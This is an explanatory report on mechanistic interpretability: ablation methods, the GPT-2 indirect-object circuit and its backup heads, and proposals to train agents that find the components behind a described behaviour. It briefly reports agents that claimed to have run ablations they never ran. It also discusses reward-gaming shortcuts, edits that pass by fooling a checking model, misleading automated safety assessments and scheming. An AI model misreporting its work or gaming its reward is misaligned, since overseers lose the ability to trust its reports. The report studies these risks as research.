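# Training agents to find the model components behind a described behaviour, with rewards that penalise side effects

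## Circuits, ablation and how components have been found by hand

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network do and how they pass results to one another to produce an output. Researchers often start by picking one behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name, and looking for the parts that produce it, mostly by switching parts off and watching what changes. People have done most of this by hand, one behaviour at a time. In 2026 a few researchers began training agents to do it. The agent is meant to take a description of a behaviour and switch parts off until it finds the ones responsible, and it loses reward for breaking anything unrelated.

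A component is a part of a model that a researcher can switch off separately. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that together carry out a behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit, for how well it would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Between input and output, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back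 in, so the final stream is the sum of the token's original representation and everything the components have added.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head compares a "query" from that position with "keys" from the positions up to and including it to determine how much weight each one gets. It then copies a transformed version of their contents, the "values", according to those weights. An experimenter can therefore disturb where a head reads from without disturbing what it copies, or vice versa.

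An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream and writes a fixed pattern back in proportion to that number. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes how one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Some researchers therefore study learned features instead of neurons. These features are directions in the model's activity that a second network has extracted, and the researchers hope that each one stands for a single thing.

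Researchers usually test on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer, so it has 144 heads in total. Every component reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so every component connects to every later one. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections, treating a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, but it is still far too large for anyone to try every combination, because the 144 heads alone allow about 2 × 10⁴³ different choices of which to switch off.

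### Switching a component off

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value and letting the rest of the model run as usual. Suppose an attention head's output, simplified to one number, is 5 on the sentence under study, 3 on average over many sentences, and −1 on a similar sentence with different names. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation sets it to 3, and activation patching sets it to −1, the value from the other sentence.

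*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching in most situations because it lets the experimenter choose what to remove. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" changes only the landmark, leaving the language and the fact that the sentence calls for a place as they were. Zeroing the same component would remove all three.

Another drawback of zero ablation is that it removes a head's average output along with the information the head carries, and later components may rely on that average as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy, suspected this was the reason, and used mean ablation instead. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that zeroing one head in the last attention layer of a small model sometimes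 raised the score of the correct token, even though the head had been contributing to that score. The final normalisation step, which rescales the stream, caused this. Removing the head's output made the stream smaller, so the step amplified everything that remained.

So "we ablated the head" is an incomplete description of an experiment. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places ablation methods on one scale, where +1 means the component carries its normal signal, 0 means the signal is gone, and −1 means the component carries the signal for the opposite answer. Patching from an opposite prompt gives −1, while the values for zero and mean ablation vary from prompt to prompt. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes choosing the replacement that does the least harm, and notes that the field has no consensus on best practice.

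### Measuring what changed

After an ablation, the researcher needs to measure the damage. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Mary" and "John", and "Mary" is correct. An ablation lowers the model's probability for "Mary" from 0.8 to 0.5 and raises its probability for "John" from 0.2 to 0.5.

- Logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. Here it falls from 1.4 to 0.
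- Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct token. Here it rises from 0.22 to 0.69.
- KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler) compares the whole distribution before and after: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. It would be 0 if nothing had changed.

With a full vocabulary, the measures can disagree. An ablation can make "the" more likely than either name without changing the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but cross-entropy and KL divergence will both change. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust logit difference most when looking for components, because components add to it roughly linearly. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn that a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can look like an improvement, because it also weakens a confident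 wrong answer.

### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation can test whether components are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. They are necessary if the behaviour fails when the researcher ablates them, and sufficient if it survives when the researcher ablates everything else.

Suppose heads A and B each copy the right name to the output, and either one is enough. If we ablate A, the model still outputs the name, so A is not necessary. It also does so if we ablate everything except A, so A is sufficient. Now suppose instead that A locates the name and B writes it, so the model needs both. Ablating A then destroys the behaviour, which makes A necessary, but A cannot produce the name alone, so it is not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and note that both can occur in real transformers.

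Tests of whether a component is sufficient can also mislead. Researchers often run patching in reverse: they run the model on a prompt where the behaviour is absent, paste in one component's output from a prompt where it is present, and check whether the behaviour returns. The same guide gives a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Pasting in the neuron's output alone restores the behaviour, but only because that output already contains the result of the head's work. If the head is ablated and the neuron is kept, the circuit fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, that a simpler circuit preserves it, and that the effect holds on new examples.

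### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best-known analysis done by hand is Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification (IOI). Given "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the ablations, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, which kept the grammatical structure but left no single name as the right answer.

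They then worked backwards from the output with a technique they named path patching. It replaces one head's output with its value on a three-name sentence, but only along the direct route to a chosen destination. Every other head is held at its normal output. If the logit difference falls, the head matters to that destination.

Patching the path from any of three heads to the logits caused a large drop in the score. These heads give most of their attention to the correct name (0.59 on average), and the researchers guessed that the heads copy whatever they attend to. To check this, they passed the representations of names through each head's copying weights alone. The same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these three the Name Mover heads. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, and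 patching them raised the score.

To find out why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not John, the researchers patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries. Four heads stood out, all of which attend mainly to the second "John". Patching them made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John", so the researchers named the four S-Inhibition heads, where S is the subject of the sentence. Further experiments separated two kinds of information these heads pass on, the repeated name's position and its identity. Feeding in the heads' outputs from sentences where the first two names had swapped places took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means the model favoured John. Scrambling the identity of the repeated name but keeping its position lowered the difference only to 2.45. The heads therefore transmit mostly the name's position and only secondarily its identity.

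Two more rounds of the same procedure reached the early layers, where heads detect that a name has occurred before. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Below, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role | Test that exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the unrepeated name to the output | Direct effect on the logits (score falls) |
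| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to | Direct effect on the logits (score rises) |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name | Effect on Name Mover queries |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where | Effect on S-Inhibition values and keys |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same signal by another route | Effect on S-Inhibition values and keys |
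| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each position which token preceded it | Effect on Induction keys |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names once the Name Movers are gone | Direct effect on the logits after ablating all Name Movers |

Mean-ablating every head outside the circuit left the logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. The analysis also led to the prediction that, if the model works by spotting repetition, repeating the correct name should confuse it. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while repeating the other name did not increase errors.

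But faithfulness turned out to be a weak test. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the complete circuit did. Wang and colleagues added a completeness test, which ablates the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checks whether the two still agree. They did agree when the ablated heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads where circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, almost the entire original effect, and most of those sets had no obvious interpretation. The circuit also leaves every MLP layer running. Ablating any one MLP layer after the first made little difference, but ablating all of them after the first pushed the logit difference down to −1.1. The 26 heads are sufficient only when the twelve MLP layers are also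 running, and the study did not establish what those layers contribute to the task.

### Why ablating a Name Mover changes so little

Wang and colleagues did not expect to find the backup heads. They ablated all three Name Movers together to check that they had not missed any heads doing the same job, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads then supplied the name. Ablating a single Name Mover is even less informative, since the other two still supply the name even without the backups. A researcher who ranked components by the effect of ablating each one alone would therefore underrate some of the most important heads in the circuit.

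Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect again. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them along with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together. They also proved that a fully dormant backup and a head that does nothing can get identical scores on any measure that tests one component at a time in the intact model. In practice, ranking heads by single ablation placed a known backup above another head only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew once the Name Movers were removed raised that to 94%. Any searcher, human or trained, has to ablate components in combination to find such heads reliably, and this method still requires someone to have found the Name Movers first.

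The negative heads account for part of the compensation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that these heads lower the score of whatever token earlier components are already predicting, provided it occurs in the text. Ablating the Name Movers leaves little to suppress, so the score recovers without any head changing its function. This explains 39% of the compensation on IOI. The backup heads also contribute, by a different mechanism.

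Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks that can work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, which counts against dropout as a general explanation. Rushing and Nanda then found compensation for the ablation of single heads on ordinary text in several model families. In their worked example, a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varies widely between tokens, and they doubted that a single mechanism explained it.

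Ahmad and colleagues think that certain components push against the main signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, and stop when the signal is removed. In their account, no component switches on to compensate. On IOI, seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach fit this pattern, which is good evidence for those seven but leaves three unexplained. Heimersheim and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is partial. If later components make up about 70% of a loss, the figure they cite from the Hydra study, ablating an important component still shows 30% of its true effect. That is little reassurance for the Name Movers, where only 5% was left.

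### Why the work is slow

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine that studies like this one follow. The researcher chooses a behaviour, builds a dataset that elicits it and picks a metric. They then decide whether the components will be whole heads, single neurons, or heads at particular token positions. Over many rounds of patching, they remove whatever the behaviour does not need, and they usually start again with slightly different data or finer components.

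Little of this carries over to other behaviours. Another circuit found by hand in GPT-2 small concerns sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. Studying it required new sentences, new neutral versions of them (with years ending in 01) and a different metric, the probability on valid years minus the probability on invalid ones. Late MLP layers turned out to do the comparison, and the IOI analysis had set MLPs aside. Even the same behaviour needs new work in a slightly larger model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names at all, so the Name Mover explanation did not carry over directly.

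Forming and testing hypotheses also takes time. After patching shows that a head matters, a researcher must work out what it does and design an experiment that could disprove that explanation. Wang and colleagues list checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads that they skipped for lack of time. Programs such as ACDC, introduced by Conmy and colleagues, automate the repeated patching, but they start the search from scratch for each behaviour.

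### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses using a policy, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given state. In a search for components, the state might be a list of which heads are still on together with the current logit difference, and the actions might be to ablate one more head or to stop. The reward might be +0.1 for removing a head the behaviour does not need and −1 for breaking the behaviour. Training runs the search many times and shifts the policy towards actions that led to a higher total reward, with later rewards usually counting slightly less than earlier ones. Khadka sets up the pruning of GPT-2 small's connections in this form. Training such an agent requires no examples of correct circuits, only a score computed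 by running the model. This matters because people have worked out only a small number of circuits by hand.

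## Proposals to give the search to an agent

The idea of training one model to inspect another predates the first attempts to find circuits this way by several years. *Automating Auditing* (Hubinger, 2021) begins with a game for three people. An attacker alters a language model so that it breaks a stated rule, for instance by training it on false facts about capital cities. An auditor studies the altered model, including its internals, and describes what is wrong with it. A judge who knows what the attacker did scores the description. Once people could play the game well, Hubinger wanted to train a language model as the auditor, first on pairs of altered models and correct descriptions, and later on scores from human judges.

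This auditor would produce a description of a fault rather than a list of components. The plan assumes that someone can find a way to give one network another network as input, and Hubinger suggested turning the weights into special tokens. He also warned that if every altered model started as the same original, the auditor could memorise the original and report whatever differed. A policy that works only on GPT-2 small could similarly memorise which heads usually matter without learning how to search.

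In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) came closer to ablation. He imagined two models, an Agent and a Surgeon. The Surgeon looks for changes to the Agent's internal state that make it perform badly, and the Agent trains to withstand them. The discussion under the post included a suggestion to penalise the Surgeon for the size of its edits, an early idea similar to a penalty for side effects. However, a small edit can still do a lot of damage if it changes something the whole model relies on. Jermyn's aim was to make the Agent more robust, and the Surgeon's edits were only a means to that.

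In *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, Nanda (2023) called automated circuit finding the "holy grail" but advised against rushing to it. He counted about three well-understood circuits in real language models and thought researchers should perhaps wait until they had at least 20 varied ones. He worried that people who skip the slow work easily fool themselves, because they have too few known answers to check a new method against. He also noted that ablating the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small breaks all the model's behaviour. An agent rewarded only for making the target behaviour fail could therefore choose that layer every time, whatever behaviour was described.

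Later proposals differ in how much of the researcher's work they give to the agent. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including coming up with ideas. Its author thought current AI could already do a good deal of the first but was much more sceptical about the second. Finding components by repeated ablation belongs to the first kind, at least while people choose the tests and the actions the agent can take.

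### From a correction to an edit

In January 2026 Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, set out a detailed plan that starts from a plain-language request and ends with a changed model. The user is an expert in some other field who knows nothing about neural networks. In his running example, a doctor asks a medical model what it took into account when it gave its advice on surgery, learns that the patient's hair colour played a part, and replies that hair colour should not matter. An agent built on a language model then takes five steps:

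1. It turns the correction into a hypothesis about which components carry the faulty assumption.
2. It locates those components, using ablation to check that they affect the prediction.
3. It tries several possible edits on held-out cases, predicts the side effects of each and picks the one that fixes the fault with the least damage.
4. It makes that edit permanent.
5. It tests the edited model on further cases and reports what changed.

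All five steps are plans. Barez calls the agenda "not a finished system" and reports no experiments. Tools for some of the steps exist separately, such as methods for extracting features and for erasing a concept from a model's weights, but he has yet to show an agent choosing among them. Unlike an agent trained by reinforcement learning, this one could learn without changes to its own weights. It would log which tools had worked on earlier corrections and use that record as context for the next one.

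The plan is most specific about side effects. Suppose a neuron becomes active when the patient is 72. It might respond to age, to any number above 50, or to medical risk in general. If it responds to risk, ablating it to remove an age bias would also remove sound medical reasoning. Barez would have the agent test the neuron on a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few, to see which one activates it. When comparing edits, the agent would measure damage to related abilities separately from damage to unrelated ones. Separating them seems right, because an average could hide a serious loss in the abilities closest to the target. After the edit, the agent would check whether the fault had come back in another form, such as a model that no longer uses "age" but gives extra weight to "date of birth".

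I would question one assumption: that if an edit fixes the problem, the agent must have found the right components.

 

Barez treats a successful fix as evidence that the agent located the fault correctly, but ablating a component that only passes the faulty result along would also fix the behaviour. Breaking the model's ability to discuss surgery at all would too, although the scan for side effects should catch that. In the hair-colour example, the agent edits the model until a second model, trained to answer questions about the first one's activity, answers that hair colour has no influence. The agent then uses the same second model to check the edit, so an edit that only made the second model's answers wrong would pass. The planned tests on the first model's actual recommendations therefore matter more than those answers. Barez also accepts that networks are redundant and that no edit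 can guarantee the complete removal of a behaviour. An agent might miss components like the backup heads in the IOI circuit.

### Rewarding the method

A 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, proposes giving agents much more of the work. It assumes AI agents about as good as research scientists at leading labs, and would reward them for inventing new interpretability methods. A method processes the model once, without access to the test tasks, and stores what it finds. A second agent then attempts those tasks with and without the stored findings. The reward grows with the improvement in performance and with the computation saved, averaged over the tasks.

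One such task is to predict which of several examples would improve a model most if it trained on them. Anyone can check the answer by training on each example in turn. This is slow, but the same results can be used to test every method the agents invent afterwards. The author guesses that about 25 tasks of this sort would be enough to divide between training and testing.

The post rules out using another model as the judge, because under heavy optimisation the inventing agent would learn the judge's biases and might learn nothing about the network. This excludes some of the goals that matter most for safety, such as finding situations in which a model behaves badly, since in practice a judge has to decide what counts as bad. The author also doubts that the stored findings would help to detect scheming, where a model covertly works towards a goal of its own. If that goal extends well beyond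 the length of any text in the training tasks, there is little reason to expect the findings to represent it. Even if the rewards work, the author gives only a 5% chance of completely translating the network into understandable parts, and a 15% chance that methods which ignore the internals will do better on every task.

Locating components largely meets the post's standard, but only after someone has turned the description into test inputs, because the effect of an ablation is a number measured by running the model on them. Turning the description into inputs is easy for "completes the sentence with the right name", but for "flatters the user" somebody has to decide which replies count as flattery, which again raises the problem of the judge.

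Agents have since done well on related problems with measurable goals. *Discovering Concept Editing Algorithms with LLM Agents*, from a group called d_model, describes agents that invented ways to erase a concept from a model's activity. Their methods hid the concept from nonlinear detectors better than LEACE, an existing technique, and disturbed the rest of the activity no more than LEACE does. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that developed methods for reducing ten kinds of alignment failure. The best methods reduced the failures while preserving general ability, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours. Neither project involved finding the components behind a behaviour, but both scored methods on their side effects as well as on the intended change.

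Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), explain why such results may not extend to alignment research as a whole. Much of that research is hard to supervise, and agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive. An agent that searches for components faces a smaller version of this problem when it reports what a circuit does, because the ablation scores measure only whether the circuit matters.

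### Search, prompting and training

Discussions of automated interpretability often conflate three different things. One is plain search, a fixed procedure that starts afresh for each behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version that works backwards from the output, ablating one component or connection at a time and using a threshold to decide which ones belong in the circuit. A faster version, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of patching each connection and ranks the connections. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* applies a similar idea by contrasting prompts to find the neurons associated with a behaviour.

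A prompted agent is a general language model with instructions and tools. It can read a description in ordinary English and change its plan after a surprising result, but its weights stay the same. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes an agent that plans and runs tests on anything from one neuron to a whole model, then writes an explanation of what it tested or code that imitates it. Given a neuron, this agent starts with the component and ends with a description, which is the reverse of the task in this report. MAIA, a related agent, also relies on prompting. Such agents can misreport their work. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes cases where an agent claimed to have run ablations but its code showed that it hadn't, and he now sees checking agents' work as the bottleneck.

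A trained policy, such as the one in Khadka's MechRL, changes its weights in response to reward, so what it learns from one search can affect the next. A plain search can also use machine learning. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) used it to choose which connections to ablate to reduce toxic text from GPT-2, but their procedure would have to start again for another behaviour. A system that uses a language model may or may not be a trained policy, because researchers can train the model by reward or only prompt it.

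### How much of this exists

A complete system would take a description, return components, measure side effects and work on behaviours it was not trained on. No published system appears to do all four. Li and colleagues' search returns connections and does little damage elsewhere, but it needs a dataset of bad outputs and a new run for each behaviour. Prompted agents accept descriptions and can attempt new behaviours, but whether they measure side effects depends on their tools and instructions.

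The trained systems have different gaps. One policy that ablates attention heads runs each ablation on a control set as well as on the target task, so it can measure side effects. However, its input can only select one of two tasks as the target, so it cannot be used for a third. Iqbal's *Can an LLM Learn to Investigate Another LLM?* describes Circuit Detective, a language model trained by reward to ablate heads. Its reward has no term for side effects, and training failed both on randomised targets and on IOI. Iqbal's long-term goal, not yet achieved, is an agent that someone can point at a new model and a chosen behaviour, which is close to the complete system.

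### The case for a plain search

If a plain search is reliable and needs few resources, there is little reason to train an agent. Li and colleagues reduced GPT-2's toxic output by ablating 12 of its 11,600 connections (a finer count gives about 32,000). They needed only a small set of examples and did not need a policy trained on other behaviours.

Whether training an agent saves computation overall depends on how many behaviours people want to study and how much computation the alternative takes. Suppose training takes 100,000 forward passes, after which the agent needs 20 for each behaviour. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once takes 144 passes, so the agent saves 124 per behaviour and needs more than 800 behaviours to offset its training. If the alternative is to test some 32,000 connections one by one, the agent offsets its training by the fourth behaviour. But attribution patching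 can estimate the effects of all the connections with two forward passes and one backward pass. This agent would never save computation compared with attribution patching, so it would be worth training only if it gave better answers.

Training also adds a source of error. After a plain search, a researcher can look up the score of a missing component to see why the program rejected it. A trained agent may have left the component out because it does not matter, or may never have tried it because choosing it seldom earned a reward in training. Telling these apart requires a second search, and a search good enough to check the agent could have been used instead of the agent.

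The argument is weaker where components back each other up, as the Name Movers and their backups do. A policy might learn from many circuits which combinations are worth trying, which would be an advantage over testing components one at a time. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to compare the agent with searches that also ablate components together, on behaviours not used in its training, and count the compute used to train it.

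## Turning a description into tests and a list of removable parts

An agent cannot compute a score from the sentence "the model makes verbs agree with their subjects". Someone has to write inputs on which the model does this, then choose a metric that falls when the behaviour breaks and others that should stay the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that researchers don't define tasks formally, so in practice the dataset defines the task. An agent will look for whatever produces the scores on that dataset, even if the person who wrote the sentence meant something else.

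### From the sentence to a set of tests

Tests for subject-verb agreement can use sentence openings that call for a verb, such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". The set needs both singular and plural subjects. If a component raises the score of "are" by a fixed amount whatever the subject, ablating it would look like damage to agreement on plural sentences alone. On an even mix, the loss on plural sentences cancels the gain on singular ones, so the component correctly shows no net effect. The set should also exclude sentences the model gets wrong, since the model doesn't show the behaviour on them.

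Each sentence then needs a partner that differs only in the property being tested, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Patching from the partner removes the plural but keeps the idea of a parent and the expectation of a verb. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used pairs like this for four sentence structures. Many fast search methods accept only such pairs, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit analysis, includes templates that turn a user's own dataset into tasks of this form.

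Paired prompts have to line up token by token. Li and Janson give the example of adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of". Every later word shifts one place, so patching puts the model's activity for "a" where its activity for "city" should be. They had the same problem with misspelled words and with directions given in a different order. A description like "is rude to the user" would probably be harder to test this way, because a rude prompt and a polite one seldom match word for word. For such behaviours, the experimenter has to replace a component's output with a constant instead.

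The metric for agreement is the logit difference between the matching verb form and the other form. Marks and colleagues describe theirs as a difference of log probabilities, which is the same number, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same total. Say the model averages 3.0 and an ablation brings it down to 0.1. Agreement has gone, but a model that the ablation had reduced to producing noise would also score about 0. Only a control set can separate the two cases. A small one might look like this:

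| Input | Wanted result after the ablation |
|---|---|
| "The parents", "The parent" (target) | No preference for the matching verb |
| "The parents hurt" | Still prefers "themselves" to "himself" |
| "She bought two" | Still prefers "books" to "book" |
| "Tomorrow the parents" | Still prefers "will" to "did" |
| Ordinary web text, without its verbs | Nearly the same probabilities for every token |

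The middle rows test behaviours closely related to the target. Choosing "themselves" depends on information that the subject is plural, just as choosing "are" does, so an ablation that removes that information early on will fail those tests. A test on ordinary text could easily miss this damage. If an ablation ruins one prediction in 200, with a KL divergence of 2 each time, the average over the text rises by only 0.01. Ordinary text is also full of verbs, so unless the experimenter leaves those positions out, the agent loses reward for disrupting the target behaviour.

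Whether "themselves" belongs among the controls depends on what the person meant. Someone interested in how the model handles grammatical number would put it in the target set.

### Two readings, two sets of components

The word "subject" is also ambiguous when a sentence has more than one. After "The athlete that the managers", the next verb ("like") agrees with "managers". After "The athlete that the managers like", the next verb ("does") agrees with "athlete", so the model has to use a subject from before the inserted clause. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, Marks and colleagues found that the long-distance case uses components that detect the start of the inserted clause and help carry the subject's number to its end. Its circuit overlapped heavily with the one for an inserted phrase such as "near the cars", and less with the circuits for the two short-distance cases. An agent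 tested only on neighbouring subjects and verbs would have no reason to find the boundary detectors. The long-distance circuit is a partial picture, though, because the version they inspected had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

Rai and colleagues checked how common this is. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task itself, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. Then they tested circuits on the inputs of other variants. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction only for 86 and in neither for 7. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

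Putting both readings into one dataset doesn't solve this. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box problems, the search returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits combined, which could not be inferred from its scores.

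But two different lists of components can also come from the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models, using one copying task and varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common words, but they worked about equally well on both. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. Even repeating the search on words of the same frequency gave different lists. So when two readings of a description produce different components, running each list on the other reading's tests shows whether the difference matters. Rai and colleagues did this, allowing for noise, and most of their pairs still failed in at least one direction.

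### Writing the requirements down

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, have the researcher state what the components should and should not do, and search for components that fit. They wanted the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable in simple arithmetic. Suppose a prompt sets x to 42 and y to 30 and asks for x + y, so the answer is 72. They imposed two requirements:

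- Value dependence: patching the components from a prompt where x is 62 should change the answer to 92.
- Operation invariance: patching them from a prompt that asks for x − y should leave the answer at 72.

Each of the model's 1,640 heads and MLP layers gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and its output becomes w times its normal value plus (1 − w) times its value on the other prompt. Gradient descent, which adjusts numbers in small steps to reduce an error, tunes the weights to meet the requirements, while a penalty keeps the number of patched components small. The researchers then rounded every weight to 0 or 1. They trained the weights on 90 examples, tested them on another 90, and counted an answer as correct if its first digit was correct.

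| Requirements used in the search | Answer follows the new x | Answer ignores the new operation | Components found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (nothing patched) | 18% | 91% | – |
| Value dependence | 93% | 11% | 10 MLP layers, mostly late |
| Both | 84% | 82% | 9 heads, mostly in middle layers, and 1 MLP layer |

When the search only had to satisfy value dependence, it picked layers that probably write out the finished answer. Replacing the finished answer makes the output follow x, but also everything else in the other prompt. Adding operation invariance ruled those layers out. The two lists share only one component, MLP layer 27. Someone who asked for "the components that make the answer depend on x" could reasonably have meant either list.

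The ten components found with both requirements also worked on multiplication, which the search had never used (84% and 91%). This is good evidence that they fetch a value, although the experiment was a proof of concept on one model and patched only each component's contribution at the last token. Operation invariance serves the same purpose as the near neighbours in the agreement example, and here it changed almost the entire set of components the search found.

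### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on the same principle. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with 23 attributes in all. Each of its 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude. A method has to find the part of the model's activity that holds one attribute. To test it on continents, the experimenter gives the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces that part with the same part taken from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia", but when the same patch is applied to "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

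RAVEL reports three scores. Cause is the share of patches that change the targeted attribute to its new value. Iso is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

A method that changes nothing scores about 50% on that average, because its Cause is near 0 and its Iso is near 100%. In Llama2-7B, swapping the entire representation at the end of the city's name scored about 40%. Features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that extracts learned features, scored 47% to 49%, slightly worse than changing nothing. The best method, MDAS, uses gradient descent to find a set of directions in the model's activity. It scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new wordings. Its training examples include attributes that the patch must not change, and leaving those out lowered its scores to 56.5% and 57.3%.

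Every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble changing a city's country without changing its language, or its latitude without its longitude, although language and continent could be separated. An agent that loses reward for disturbing the language when its target is the country may therefore be penalised for a property of the model that no choice of components can avoid. The obvious remedy is to report such pairs separately from the rest of the control set. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, illustrates a clean edit with country and language, the pair that proved hard to separate in *RAVEL*. In its example, Paris moves to Japan but its people still speak French.

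MDAS needs a person to choose the token position, and it learns a separate set of directions for each attribute. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a network to do both jobs from a phrase such as "the country of a city". The network reads the phrase together with the activity of Llama3-8B on two prompts, say "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris". It then takes three steps:

1. It turns the phrase into a vector, and uses the vector to score every pairing of a token in one prompt with a token in the other. Here it picks "nna", the end of "Vienna", and "Paris".
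2. It computes 128 directions, out of a space of 4,096 dimensions, that should hold the country.
3. It copies the activity along those directions from "Paris" to "nna": new = old + Rᵀ(R × other − R × old), where R is the matrix of chosen directions. Llama should now continue "Vienna is in" with "France".

With a separate network for each type of entity, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% on RAVEL, against 76.0% for MDAS on the same model. With one network for all types, it averaged 80.7%. The improvement varied widely by entity type, with the score rising from 77% to 96% on verbs but by only half a point on Nobel laureates. Training HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the data as training MDAS.

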